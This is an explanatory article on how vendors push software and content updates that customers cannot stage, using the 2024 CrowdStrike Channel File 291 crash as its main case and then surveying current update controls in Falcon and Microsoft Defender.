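# Software and firmware updates that vendors push and customers cannot stage

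## What does it mean to stage an update?

A software update changes the programs or settings on a computer that is already in use. Vendors, the companies that make and maintain software or hardware, issue updates to repair faults, close security holes and add features. Any update can also break something, so organisations with many machines tend to stage updates. They install the new version on a small group of machines, watch that group for a while, and install it on more machines only if nothing goes wrong.

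Staging of this kind requires the operator to choose when each machine changes. The operator is the organisation that runs the machines and answers for what happens on them, whether it owns or rents the hardware. Its control over updates varies greatly between products, and with some the vendor chooses when machines change. The best-known case is the file from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) cites this case at the start of its account of how Meta releases its own software.

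Software and configuration changes trigger a large share of outages. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* sorts a sample of thousands of the company's internal outage reports from 2010 to 2017 by trigger, with new program versions accounting for 37% and configuration changes for 31%. Those figures are old and come from one company, but Reuters' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech outages* (2026) reports that experts suspect a link between patching and some recent major outages.

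### From the vendor's build system to a running machine

An update usually starts as an edit to source code. A build system turns the code into an installable file and stores it, and automated tests check that it works. Google's *Canarying Releases* treats this sequence as the base of any reliable release process. The vendor then signs the file with a cryptographic signature that only the holder of the vendor's private key can produce, and places it in a repository, a server from which machines download software.

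*ASSURED* (2018), a paper on updating embedded devices, describes *The Update Framework*, a general design for securing repositories. In this design, a program on each machine contacts the repository at intervals and downloads a signed list of what is available. It checks the signatures, starting from keys the machine received at manufacture or installation, and fetches new files as needed. The design splits signing among several roles and can require several keys for each, so that someone who steals one key cannot pass off a false update.

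A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the file works. A faulty update from the real vendor will pass a signature check.

For an operator, a vendor pushes an update if publishing the file is enough to change the customer's machine, and the customer fetches it if the customer's own decision or schedule starts the installation. Engineers draw the line differently, calling an update a pull if the receiving machine starts the exchange and a push if the server does. That distinction is a poor guide for operators because many vendors install an agent, a program that runs on each machine and takes instructions or data from the vendor's servers. An agent may contact the server every few minutes and install whatever it finds, which is technically a pull even though the operator has decided nothing.

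### Rings, bake time, pinning and rollback

The groups of machines that receive a staged release in turn are called rings. The first and smallest ring is called the canary, after the birds miners once carried to detect gas. The wait between rings is called the bake time.

Ubuntu, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, releases updates in rings on a public schedule. According to Ubuntu's *Phased updates*, a new version of a package (a program bundled for installation) goes to 10% of machines first. Every six hours an automated job checks for regressions, which are faults that the old version did not have. If it finds none, it adds another 10%, so the update reaches everyone after 54 hours. If it finds one, it sets the percentage to zero, and machines stop installing the update. Each machine computes a number between 0 and 100 from the package name, the version and its machine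 ID, and installs the update once the published percentage exceeds that number. Because the version is part of the calculation, different machines go first each time. The operator can switch phasing off, according to Ubuntu's *About apt upgrade and phased updates*, and Ubuntu never phases security updates.

A vendor and an operator can both stage the same update, but their staging protects different things. In guidance co-written with the FBI and Australia's cyber agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) advises vendors to release in phases, keep an emergency stop, and let customers control the schedule. CISA notes that a vendor may send an update for on-premises products to a subset of customers first. This limits the damage across the vendor's customer base, but an operator in that subset could have its entire fleet in the first group. Ubuntu draws machine by machine, which spreads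 the risk more evenly, so about 1,000 of an operator's 10,000 machines would fall in the first 10%. An operator that wants to be sure some of its machines stay on the old version needs its own rings, or groups of machines that it updates in turn.

Rings also depend on somebody noticing the fault during the bake time, which can be hard. Google gives an example in which a new version fails 20% of requests and the canary takes 5% of the traffic. The error rate for the whole service is then only 1%, which barely shows on an overall graph but is obvious when engineers plot the two versions separately. Meta's system automatically compares machines that have the change with similar machines that do not, and in most cases it restores the old version when a check fails. False alarms are the main ongoing problem, because engineers stop investigating checks that often fire for no reason. KL and colleagues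 report that a year's work cut Meta's false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%.

Some faults, such as crashes, are easy to catch. Others appear only after hours of traffic. Google warns that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs overnight, when traffic is light, can miss them.

The last ring must also receive the same software that the first ring tested. If each ring downloads the latest version on its own day, and the vendor publishes a new one just before the last ring updates, that ring gets software no earlier ring has tested. Operators can prevent this by pinning a component, which keeps it at a named version until they change it. Ubuntu offers dated snapshots of its package archive partly so that every stage of a rollout can use identical packages. The remaining tool is rollback, which returns a component to its earlier version after a fault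 appears.

### How many machines a fault reaches

Suppose a fleet of 10,000 machines is updated in three rings. The first ring, the canary, updates 100 machines, or 1% of the fleet. After a bake time of 4 hours, the second ring brings the total to 1,000, or 10%. After a further bake time of 24 hours, the third ring opens at hour 28 and covers the rest.

| Time from first release until the fault shows | Machines hit, with rings | Machines hit, all at once |
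|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 100 | 10,000 |
| 6 hours | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 hours | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 months | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In general, the share of the fleet harmed by a faulty update equals the share in the rings that opened before anyone detected the fault. If a fraction p of N machines has been updated by then, the update harms p × N machines. *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same product for the number of users exposed at the first stage of a rollout.

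The rule slightly overstates the harm in the six-hour case, because at hour 6 the 900 machines of the second ring have had the update for only two hours, and a quick rollback might reach them before they fail. It understates the harm from rare faults. Suppose a fault affects only machines with an unusual network card, and the fleet has ten of them. A canary of 100 machines chosen at random will include at least one of the ten only about 10% of the time. The other 90% of the time, the canary shows no fault and the update goes out to the second ring. An operator can improve the odds by including every type of hardware and workload in the canary.

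This arithmetic doesn't help with the three-month fault, and such faults do occur. Microsoft 365, the company's email and office service, had a large outage in November 2026, which Microsoft traced to a defect in a July update. The defect lay dormant until a failover of the Teams service coincided with a 14% drop in gateway capacity, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). Catching it would have required a bake time of about four months. Few operators could wait that long, because other releases queue up behind the one under test, as KL and colleagues point out, and any security fix in the update is delayed too.

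### Code, content and remote services

The examples so far mostly involve a new version of a program, but vendors can also change other things that customers rely on.

An update can change a program's code or its content, meaning the data and settings that the installed program reads. A vendor that changes the code normally gives it a new version number, which the operator can pin. Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* describes both kinds of update in one security product, Defender for Endpoint. Microsoft updates the product's software and drivers monthly. Some of that code runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can stop the whole machine. Microsoft also sends out new threat descriptions and detection logic, sometimes several times a day. It considers these updates too frequent for the monthly process, so it rolls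 them out through a faster one and keeps them out of the kernel.

Content can do as much harm as code. *Configuration Testing* (2019) notes that engineers at Facebook committed configuration changes thousands of times a day, more often than code changes, and that companies did not test configuration the way they test code. Even a correct setting can trigger an unnoticed bug already in the program.

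A version number usually describes only a program's code. If version 4.2 reads a new data file on Tuesday, it may behave quite differently than it did on Monday, but it is still version 4.2. Feature flags, which are settings that switch parts of a program on or off, can also change its behavior without changing its version. AWS's *Implement change* recommends using them to ship code with a feature turned off and turn it on later without a new deployment. An operator who has pinned version 4.2 has pinned the code but may have no control over the data files or flags. Data files can have their own version numbers, but pinning the program does not pin those.

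A remote service runs on the vendor's machines and the customer uses it over a network, so the customer receives no file. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, told NIST, the US standards agency, that it generally provides services rather than software, and takes complete responsibility for operating them. Many services publish a version number for their interface, but that number covers only the format of requests and replies. The vendor can rewrite all the software behind the interface without changing the number.

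Most AWS services have a data plane, which does the service's work, and a control plane, which configures it. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* classes a rented virtual machine that is already running as part of the data plane. The control plane launches new ones, which requires finding a physical host with spare capacity, attaching a network connection and storage, issuing credentials and applying security rules. AWS regards control planes as more complicated and so more likely to fail. A bad change to the control plane can prevent anyone from starting new machines while existing ones keep running. An operator may therefore fully control the software inside a rented machine but have no control over the system that created it.

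### Four tests of control

An operator's control over any of these changes depends on whether it can see the change beforehand, delay it, refuse it and reverse it. An operator may have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a customer who must install an update within thirty days can delay it but cannot refuse it.

Operating-system packages are easy to stage. Suppose an operator keeps a copy of Ubuntu's package archive on its own server, and its machines install only from there. The operator can see each change, because new packages reach the server before any machine gets them, and staff can compare versions and test them. It can delay a package by offering it to one ring of machines at a time. It can refuse a package by never copying it to the server, and it faces no deadline for accepting it. It can reverse a change by reinstalling the older package. An operator without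 such a server can get much of this from Ubuntu's snapshot service, which reproduces the archive as it stood at any moment since 1 March 2023. In Ubuntu's demonstration, the regular archive offers version 28.2.2 of Docker, a program for running software in isolated containers, while the snapshot for 1 May 2024 offers 24.0.7. Ubuntu warns that an older package may contain known security holes.

Reversal is the test an operator is most likely to fail in practice, even after passing the other three. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* says the usual cause is a change in how programs store or exchange data. If a new version starts compressing what it writes to disk, the old version cannot read those files, and going back breaks the service a second time. Amazon's engineers avoid this by first releasing a version that can read both formats but still writes the old one. After a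 bake time, usually a few days, they check that every server has the first release and then switch on writing in the new format. They can safely undo this second step, but once data exists in the new format they cannot return to the original version. Few customers can tell whether a vendor has taken the same care.

Some vendors block rollback on purpose. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) describes a scheme for cars in which suppliers sign their software and tie it to version numbers so that no one can install an older version. This prevents attackers from reinstalling a version with a known vulnerability, but also owners from returning to an earlier version after a bad update.

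Rollback also fixes only some failures. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), it was the remedy in 15.2% of incidents, 8.9% by undoing deployments and 6.3% by undoing configuration changes. It also requires a machine that can still start and receive instructions. A machine that crashes every time it boots may never be able to download the older version.

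## Why did customers' rollout settings not stop the CrowdStrike crash?

CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, runs an agent called the sensor on each of a customer's machines. The sensor watches what programs do and blocks behavior that looks like an attack. Before the July 2024 outage, customers could keep chosen machines one or two versions behind the latest sensor. Machines with those settings crashed too, because the settings applied only to new versions of the sensor and CrowdStrike delivered the faulty file separately.

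### Two delivery paths

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes both update paths. The first carries the sensor's program code and its built-in machine-learning models. CrowdStrike tests each new version, runs it on its own computers and gives it to early adopters before making it generally available. The customer's administrators then use a sensor update policy to assign each part of the fleet to the latest release (N), the one before it (N-1) or the one before that (N-2). A customer could build its own rings by putting a few test machines on N and its important servers on N-2.

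Mount Holyoke College's guide for its users, *Understand Crowdstrike Falcon Sensor updates*, gives about ten sensor releases a year as the normal pace and N-1 (one release behind the latest) as the default policy. At that pace, a machine on N-2 runs code that other customers have already run for more than two months.

The second path carries what CrowdStrike calls Rapid Response Content, patterns that describe how attackers behave. CrowdStrike's engineers write these patterns in a cloud system, which packs them into channel files. Online sensors download the files and save them to disk. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), this happens several times a day, and Falcon has worked this way from the start. The update policies did not cover channel files, so a machine on N-2 ran months-old sensor code with the same content as a machine on N.

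Customers had little control over this content by any of the four tests. They could not usefully inspect a channel file beforehand, because it used a proprietary binary format and CrowdStrike promised release notes for content only after the outage. They had no setting to delay it. They could refuse it only by cutting the machine off from CrowdStrike's servers, which would also have blocked every other content update. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024), which examines claims about the sensor's security, acknowledges that a network proxy can block this connection. CrowdStrike also handled reversals in normal operation. The sensor checks each file against a stored hash (a short value computed from the file's contents) before loading it, and raises an alert if anyone modifies its files, so an administrator could not simply restore an earlier version.

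These protections keep attackers from planting false channel files, but the file of 19 July really did come from CrowdStrike.

### The 21st field

The fault began with sensor version 7.11, which CrowdStrike released on 28 February 2024. This version could detect attacks that misuse named pipes, a Windows mechanism for exchanging data between programs. Ordinary programs use them all the time, so the sensor needs patterns to identify suspicious use.

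CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how these patterns work. A template type is like a blank form with a fixed set of fields, and engineers compile it into the sensor. A template instance is like a completed copy of that form, with a matching rule for each field. Channel File 291 carries the instances for named pipes. When a program creates a named pipe, Windows notifies the sensor's driver, which gathers facts about the event into a list of inputs. A component called the Content Interpreter then compares the inputs with the rules.

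The new template type defined 21 fields, but the sensor code that called the interpreter supplied only 20 inputs. No step in the build process compared the two numbers.

For nearly five months the mismatch did no harm, because every rule for field 21 was a wildcard, which matches anything, so the interpreter never needed to look up the missing input. CrowdStrike's automated tests could not reveal the problem, because their 12 fixed cases used a channel file that staff had prepared with a wildcard in that field. A stress test on 5 March could not reveal it either, because it used an instance designed to match any possible value. CrowdStrike released its first real instance the same day and three more between 8 and 24 April, all with wildcards in field 21.

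CrowdStrike's preliminary review lists those four successful releases among the reasons for trusting the next one. They were weak evidence because none had used the part of the system that later failed.

On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more instances, and one of them had a specific rule for field 21. The Content Validator, a program that checks channel files before release, compared the new file with the template's definition. Both had 21 fields, so the file passed. CrowdStrike had run a test instance through the interpreter when it introduced the template type, but it did not test each later instance this way. Loading the new file on one Windows machine with sensor 7.11 would probably have exposed the fault.

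The crash dump, a record of memory at the moment of failure, shows what happened next. The interpreter received its inputs as an array of 20 pointers, each of which held the memory address of a text record. A pointer takes up 8 bytes and the count starts at zero, so the position of any entry is:

address of entry k = start of the array + 8 × k

The twentieth input has k = 19, but the rule for field 21 set k to 20, which gives a position 160 bytes from the start, just past the end of the array. In the dump that CrowdStrike published, the first text record happened to be there, and the driver treated the record's first eight bytes as an address. The code checked that the value was not zero and then tried to read from that address. The address was invalid, so Windows stopped the machine.

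Programmers normally prevent this with a bounds check, which compares k with the length of the array before reading. The interpreter had no such check for these inputs. With one, the file would not have crashed the machine. CrowdStrike added the check on 25 July and included it in updates for all Windows sensor versions from 7.11 onward.

In CrowdStrike's full analysis, the update file matched the template's definition, but the sensor code supplied one input too few. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) makes the update sound like the source of the error, because its shorter account is that the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21. Customers' update policies did control the sensor code, but they had allowed it onto customers' machines long before July.

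Some copies of the file on crashed machines contained only zeros. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* of these files explains that the sensor had downloaded and read the real contents, but Windows crashed before it finished writing them to disk. The zeros had prompted a theory that a blank file caused the outage.

The Content Interpreter ran inside csagent.sys, a driver in the Windows kernel. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) confirms from the company's own crash reports that this driver made the invalid read, and notes that kernel code cannot fail and restart as an application can. CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to handle problematic content gracefully, but according to the Windows debugger's description of this error, ordinary error handling cannot catch it.

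Security vendors accept this risk because a kernel driver can monitor the whole system from early in startup, before some kinds of malware load. It is also harder for an attacker with administrator rights to disable.

### Seventy-eight minutes

CrowdStrike staged its sensor releases but not its Rapid Response Content. It released the new content file without trying it on a small group of machines first, and any online sensor could download it immediately.

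Staging would have worked well against this fault because a machine crashed at the next named-pipe notification after it loaded the file, so the canary machines would have started going offline almost immediately. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to only 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

The usual argument against delaying updates is that it leaves customers exposed to new attacks. On 20 July, CrowdStrike wrote that this update targeted newly observed malicious pipes, which attackers were using to control machines they had broken into. Four days later, it wrote that the update was meant to gather data on possible new techniques. If the later description is right, customers would have lost very little protection from a delay of a few hours. Even if the earlier one is right, releasing the update to a few machines an hour before the rest would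 have delayed one extra detection by an hour for most customers.

The main events, in UTC, were as follows.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 04:09 | CrowdStrike releases the faulty version of Channel File 291 |
| 19 July, 05:27 | CrowdStrike replaces it with a good version |
| 19 July, 05:30 | CrowdStrike publishes its first alert to customers |
| 19 July, 06:30 | CrowdStrike adds repair instructions to the alert |
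| 22 July | CrowdStrike introduces automated repair methods |
| 25 July, 00:00 | More than 97% of Windows sensors are online, compared with the week before the outage |
| 30 July, 00:00 | About 99% are online |

The faulty file was live for 78 minutes, until 05:27. It could crash Windows machines that ran sensor 7.11 or later and downloaded it in that time. Mac and Linux machines were not affected because they do not use Channel File 291. Windows machines that were off for the full 78 minutes received the good version when they next started. The release came in the early afternoon in Sydney and just after midnight in New York, when many American office computers were probably off but servers were still running.

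Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the crash affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft did not explain how it arrived at the number. It was not a simple count of crash reports, because Microsoft later wrote that those cover only some of the affected machines. Windows sends reports only if the customer has agreed to it, and Microsoft collects only a sample.

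The crash affected less than 1% of Windows machines, but it did much more harm than that share suggests because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update* (2024) puts the number of customers at about 29,000. Airlines worldwide cancelled 5,078 flights that day, or 4.6% of the schedule, although an unrelated outage at Microsoft's Azure cloud had also disrupted some airlines.

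### Why repair took days

CrowdStrike withdrew the file quickly, but that did little for machines that had already crashed. The sensor's driver loads early in startup and reads the channel files on disk, so an affected machine might crash again before it could download the good version. In its alert *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), CrowdStrike first advised customers to restart the machine to give it another chance to download the good file. It recommended a network cable because a wired connection comes up much faster than Wi-Fi.

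If the machine crashed again, someone had to start it in safe mode or in the Windows recovery system, delete the file in CrowdStrike's folder whose name began with C-00000291, then shut the machine down and start it again. If the machine used BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, they might also need its unique 48-digit recovery key. Some organisations kept those keys on servers that had also crashed.

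For virtual machines in the cloud, an administrator could instead detach the crashed machine's disk, attach it to a healthy machine, delete the file there and move the disk back. The administrator could also restore a copy of the disk from before 04:09, but this would lose anything the machine had written after the copy was made.

If an operator has 10,000 crashed machines and each takes ten minutes to repair, the work takes about 1,670 hours. A team of 50 people working in parallel would need around 33 hours, not counting travel between sites or the search for recovery keys.

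CrowdStrike later found ways to automate some of the work. On 23 July it added the faulty file to its cloud list of known malicious files, which could fix machines with a strong network connection even while they were crashing repeatedly.

CrowdStrike measured recovery by comparing the number of Windows sensors online with the number a week earlier. That number normally varies by about 1%, so a figure of 99% means a return to roughly normal. The 97% figure is harder to interpret because it covers all Windows sensors, including those that never crashed. If only half of them had crashed, a 3% shortfall would mean that 6% of the crashed machines were still down after almost six days.

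Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, produced the best-known estimate of the financial damage. It put the losses of the 500 largest US companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft, at about $5.4 billion, and expected insurance to cover only $540 million to $1.08 billion of that. Kovrr, which models the cost of cyber incidents, estimated that the UK economy lost £1.7 billion to £2.3 billion. Both estimates come from models rather than from losses that companies reported. Adding them together would not give a meaningful total, because they cover different things and may overlap where a large American company has British operations. They are useful mainly for showing the scale of the damage. Individual claims, such as those in Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against CrowdStrike, are more specific but also more contested.

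### What a customer two versions behind had gained

Only sensors from version 7.11 onward were vulnerable. An N-2 policy, which keeps a machine two versions behind the latest release, would have protected a machine on 19 July only if the latest release had been 7.12 or older, leaving the machine on 7.10 or older. That would have required CrowdStrike to release at most one new version in the 142 days after 7.11 came out.

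CrowdStrike almost certainly released more. At ten releases a year, 142 days would bring about four. Macnica (2025), a Japanese distributor of CrowdStrike's products, announced version 7.29 on 16 October 2025. That is 18 versions after 7.11 in less than 20 months, which is much the same pace. N-2 was therefore probably around 7.13 at the time of the outage, and even if a customer had put every server on this setting, the most cautious of the three, the servers that were online would still have crashed.

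Sensors older than version 7.11 escaped the crash. They lacked the template type for named pipes, so they presumably could not evaluate the new rules. Some machines had a legitimate reason to run older versions, because CrowdStrike offers a long-term track besides its normal releases. According to Mount Holyoke College, CrowdStrike adds a version to this track each June and December and supports it for 12 months. Red Canary's *Alert for Upcoming CrowdStrike Certificate Rotation* lists 6.58 and 7.06 among the long-term sensors for Windows IoT, an edition of Windows for specialised devices. Both predate 7.11, so a device on either version should have been safe, but one that had already moved to a long-term version from June 2024 probably was not.

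Mount Holyoke College notes that CrowdStrike recommends staying within two versions of the latest sensor (N-2) to keep its breach warranty. If the same terms applied in July 2024, customers on the normal track whose sensors were too old to crash had fallen further behind than CrowdStrike recommended.

Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2 may have been another exception. An early version of CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) listed them as unaffected without giving a reason, but a later version of the alert left that line out.

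The N-2 setting kept the faulty code in sensor 7.11 off machines for only two or three months, and the fault took almost five months to appear. If CrowdStrike had sent its first specific rule for field 21 on 5 March, when 7.11 was six days old, only machines on N would have had the faulty code. Staging would have protected machines on N-1 and N-2, even though the content reached every machine at once. As CrowdStrike released further versions, 7.11 became N-1 and then N-2, and by about the middle of May all three settings allowed the faulty version.

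Keeping a machine two sensor versions behind the latest (N-2) still protected it well against faults in a new sensor version, such as one that crashed machines soon after installation. Machines on the latest version would fail first, and the customer could hold the others back. The setting did not give this protection against a fault that was entirely in the content. If CrowdStrike had written a rule that wrongly blocked a harmless program, it could have taken effect on every sensor version that supported the rule's template.

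A customer's own test machines would not have protected the rest of its fleet on 19 July either. They would have crashed promptly, but the other machines were downloading the same file at the same time.

### Is a channel file data or code?

CrowdStrike says that Rapid Response Content "is configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver". This is literally true. A channel file contains no instructions for the processor, and Windows does not load it as a driver, even though its name ends in .sys, as Windows drivers' names often do.

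CrowdStrike made its fullest case on 7 August 2024, when it replied to claims that attackers could exploit the fault. The reply describes the interpreter as a fixed sequence of text-matching steps, in which content cannot create new steps, allocate memory or perform general calculations. According to CrowdStrike, the faulty read could not write to memory, and the sensor would only have compared whatever it read, as text, with a pattern. The company concludes that an attacker could not have used the bug to take over a machine, and says that two outside security firms examined the claims and the design.

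Some of CrowdStrike's own wording supports the opposite view. Its glossary for the incident compares channel files to "instruction manuals for sensors" and defines a template instance as "a series of instructions". The root cause analysis says that the content "instructed" the interpreter to read the 21st entry. Writers often use such words loosely, so the wording is weak evidence. The crash dump is better evidence. The number k, which determined which memory the driver would read, came from the channel file. The driver's code was the same at 04:08 and 04:10, and the new file alone made the difference between a working machine and a crashed one.

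A program's behavior depends on both its code and its input. The code contains many possible paths, and the input determines which ones the processor follows. If a program reads memory at a position specified in a file, whoever writes the file chooses what the program reads. The program reads it with its own privileges, regardless of the file author's privileges, and a kernel driver runs at the most trusted level of Windows.

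How much a file can do depends on the program that reads it. A settings file with a single on/off switch can produce only two behaviors, while a script on a web page, which the browser also reads as data, can carry out almost any calculation. Channel files are much closer to the settings file. This restriction helps security by limiting what an attacker could do with a forged file. It helps reliability much less, because a single invalid read in the kernel is enough to crash a machine, and the interpreter's narrow set of operations still allowed one.

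Content can also do damage even when the software works correctly. Template instances can specify behavior for the sensor to block, so a mistaken one could stop a program that a business needs.

CrowdStrike's statement fairly answers anyone who thinks the company secretly shipped a new driver, but it does not show that the file needed less caution than a driver. Because the file counted as content, it skipped both CrowdStrike's staged rollout and the customer's update policy. It also went out without new certification tests. CrowdStrike submits each new Windows sensor to Microsoft's certification tests with the channel files current at that time, and later channel files run through the certified driver without further tests. CrowdStrike rejects reports that it bypassed any certification, and it did follow the rules, but no test of version 7.11 in February could have covered a file that engineers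 wrote in July. It would be better to decide how carefully to release a change by considering what happens to the machine if the change is wrong.

Microsoft suggests that a security product could keep a small component in the kernel to collect information and enforce decisions, and read its content in an ordinary process outside the kernel. The same invalid read would then crash only that process, which Windows could restart. CrowdStrike replies that Windows needs significant further work before a robust product can do without a kernel driver entirely. The positions are compatible because Microsoft's design also keeps a driver.

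Moving the interpreter out of the kernel would have prevented this crash, but it would not stop a bad rule from blocking a legitimate program everywhere at once. Staging limits the damage from both crashes and bad rules. David Weston of Microsoft similarly told SecurityWeek that safe deployment practices are the best tool against outages and that the choice between kernel and user mode is a much smaller part of the problem. CrowdStrike has since started releasing Rapid Response Content in rings and given customers some control over when it reaches their machines.

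## What can customers of security software hold back now?

Since the outage, CrowdStrike has added a content update policy alongside the older sensor update policy. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) explains that an administrator can give test machines, workstations and critical servers different schedules for content updates. A dashboard shows how far each release has rolled out and when each machine last received an update.

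### Falcon's content policies

CrowdStrike's *content_update_policy* lists the exact settings for administrators who configure Falcon through Terraform, a tool that applies settings from text files. Content is divided into four categories: sensor operations, system critical, vulnerability management and rapid response. For each category, the administrator assigns a group of machines to early access, general availability or a pause. Early access machines receive a release first. General availability machines receive it when CrowdStrike widens the release, or 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 24, 48 or 72 hours after that.

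The category names can mislead. The reference describes today's rapid response category as allow and block listing, which sounds much narrower than the Rapid Response Content of 2024. It names the other three categories without defining them, so it is unclear which one would now include a file like Channel File 291. Operators have reason to ask, because the rules differ between categories.

An administrator cannot pause CrowdStrike's system critical content but can pin it to a version, and the same rule applies to the *default_content_update_policy*. CrowdStrike says that pinned content in any of the four categories does not automatically update to newer versions, so on paper a customer can hold back even system critical content. CrowdStrike's example of a pinned policy, however, pins only the other three categories and leaves system critical content on general availability with a 24-hour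 delay.

The Terraform reference doesn't say when a pin expires or how long CrowdStrike keeps a version available. The choice of versions seems to be limited, because the programming interface documented in CrowdStrike's *Content Update Policies* includes a query for the versions that customers can pin in each category. If a version is removed from that list, machines already running it might keep it, while a newly built machine could no longer get it. An operator that plans to rely on a long pin needs CrowdStrike to clarify these terms first, preferably in the contract.

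The same interface has actions named override-pause, override-allow and override-revert. The name override-revert suggests that an administrator can also undo a content release, which customers could not easily do in 2024. Of the four tests, customers still fare worst on seeing a change beforehand. The dashboard shows the progress of a release, but operators mostly learn what the new rules do by running them on test machines.

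### One release, hour by hour

Suppose an operator has 10,000 machines. It puts 200 of them, including every type of hardware, in a test group on early access, and the other 9,800 in a production group on general availability with a 24-hour delay. Suppose also that CrowdStrike makes this release generally available six hours after early access begins. Six hours is only an illustration, because CrowdStrike sets the interval. For new versions of the sensor, Mount Holyoke College puts the early adopters' head start at three to five days.

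| Hour | Test group (200 machines) | Production group (9,800 machines) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Receives the release | Keeps its earlier content |
| 6 | Has run the release for 6 hours | The 24-hour delay begins |
| 30 | Has run the release for 30 hours | Receives the release |

If the release crashes machines immediately, the operator loses up to 200 of them. CrowdStrike will probably stop the release before hour 6, because other customers' early access machines are crashing too. If the fault affects only an unusual program that this operator uses, CrowdStrike may notice nothing, and the operator has until hour 30 to act. For three of the categories, the operator can pause the production group. For system critical content, it would have to pin production to the version already installed. Raising the delay to 72 hours might also work. If the new setting applies to a release that is already waiting,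 the deadline would move to hour 78. If the fault first appears at hour 40, all 10,000 machines already have the release.

The delay is only a timer, so at hour 30 the release goes to production even if the test machines are failing, unless someone intervenes. If general availability begins at 17:00 on a Friday, a 24-hour delay ends on Saturday afternoon, when few staff are watching. CrowdStrike's automation tool, Falcon Fusion, can change deployment settings, so an operator could try to build a workflow that holds back the production release when test machines go offline.

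New releases also reach the test group before earlier ones reach production. If CrowdStrike publishes content four times a day and production receives it 30 hours after the test group, production runs about five releases behind. When a test machine fails, staff have to work out which recent release caused it before they know which version is safe to pin.

Short delays can help when the vendor notices a fault quickly. CrowdStrike withdrew the July 2024 file after 78 minutes, so a one-hour delay would have been too short, but a two-hour delay would have kept it off production machines.

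### Microsoft Defender's two kinds of update

Microsoft numbers the parts of Defender separately. For April 2026, it lists version 4.18.26040.7 of the platform (the main program), version 1.1.26040.8 of the scanning engine, and version 1.451.6.0 of the security intelligence, which contains the threat definitions. The platform and engine follow Microsoft's monthly process, and the definitions follow its faster one.

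Microsoft tests each monthly update on millions of its own devices before releasing it to customers in stages. Customers can also divide their machines into groups, called rings, decide when each ring receives the update, and roll it back. Microsoft suggests putting less valuable machines in the earlier rings and advises caution when rolling back a large group.

Customers can also stage definitions through their own network or management software, send them to critical servers less often, and return to an earlier set. In 2026, Microsoft made a setting for offline definition updates on Linux machines generally available in its management portals. With offline updates, machines take definitions from a server that the customer runs.

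Defender also uses machine-learning models that run in Microsoft's cloud. Freezing the definitions on an operator's machines does not freeze those models, so Defender's classification of a file could still change overnight.

### What Microsoft requires of other vendors

The Microsoft Virus Initiative is a membership programme that gives companies that make Windows security products access to restricted Windows features, such as the one that lets a security driver start early in the boot process. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), version 3.0 of the programme requires members to test their incident response procedures, release product updates gradually using deployment rings, and monitor the results. CrowdStrike said in June 2025 that it had met all the new standards.

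In a 2025 CRN interview, *Microsoft OS Security Exec Is Working With Competitors To Improve Deployment Practices*, David Weston said that a vendor that cannot meet the requirements cannot be a partner. Dozens of vendors had met them by then, and others were still working on it. He added that the deployment rings need a good spread of locations and hardware.

Vendors owe these obligations to Microsoft. Its public membership criteria include a nondisclosure agreement, a licence agreement and yearly certification by an independent test laboratory, but they give customers no right to delay or refuse an update. Microsoft's 2025 announcement sets no minimum number of machines for each stage of a rollout and no minimum wait between stages. A vendor could therefore update 1% of its customers' machines in the morning and the rest by evening, and no customer could veto it. The staging rules also cover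 only Windows machines, so they don't protect Linux clusters.

### Moving security products out of the Windows kernel

Microsoft has also built the Windows endpoint security platform, which lets security products do more of their work outside the kernel. Its interfaces allow an ordinary process to receive notice of activity on the machine and block it. They cover files, processes, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager, which tracks internal system resources. Windows has recovery mechanisms to restore the machine if a security product or one of its rules causes a problem during startup.

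The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next*, but most products that use it have not yet been released. Bitdefender and Sophos planned their first releases for the end of 2026. CrowdStrike's Falcon and a preview of Microsoft Defender are due in the first quarter of 2027, and four other vendors have scheduled theirs for the first half of that year. Cimpanu (2026) describes the transition as partial in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel*.

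CrowdStrike plans to keep its kernel driver. Alex Ionescu, its chief technology innovation officer, calls the new platform a way to "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection. The company argues that security products have to work in the kernel because attackers do too, by exploiting some of the tens of thousands of legitimate kernel drivers.

In its 2024 analysis of Falcon's design, CrowdStrike notes that some ransomware can encrypt files so that its writes are visible only as paging, which is how Windows moves data between memory and disk. CrowdStrike considers it almost completely impractical to pass these writes to an ordinary process for a decision, because Windows may have paged out part of that process too. Some fast file operations also bypass the notifications that ordinary processes can see.

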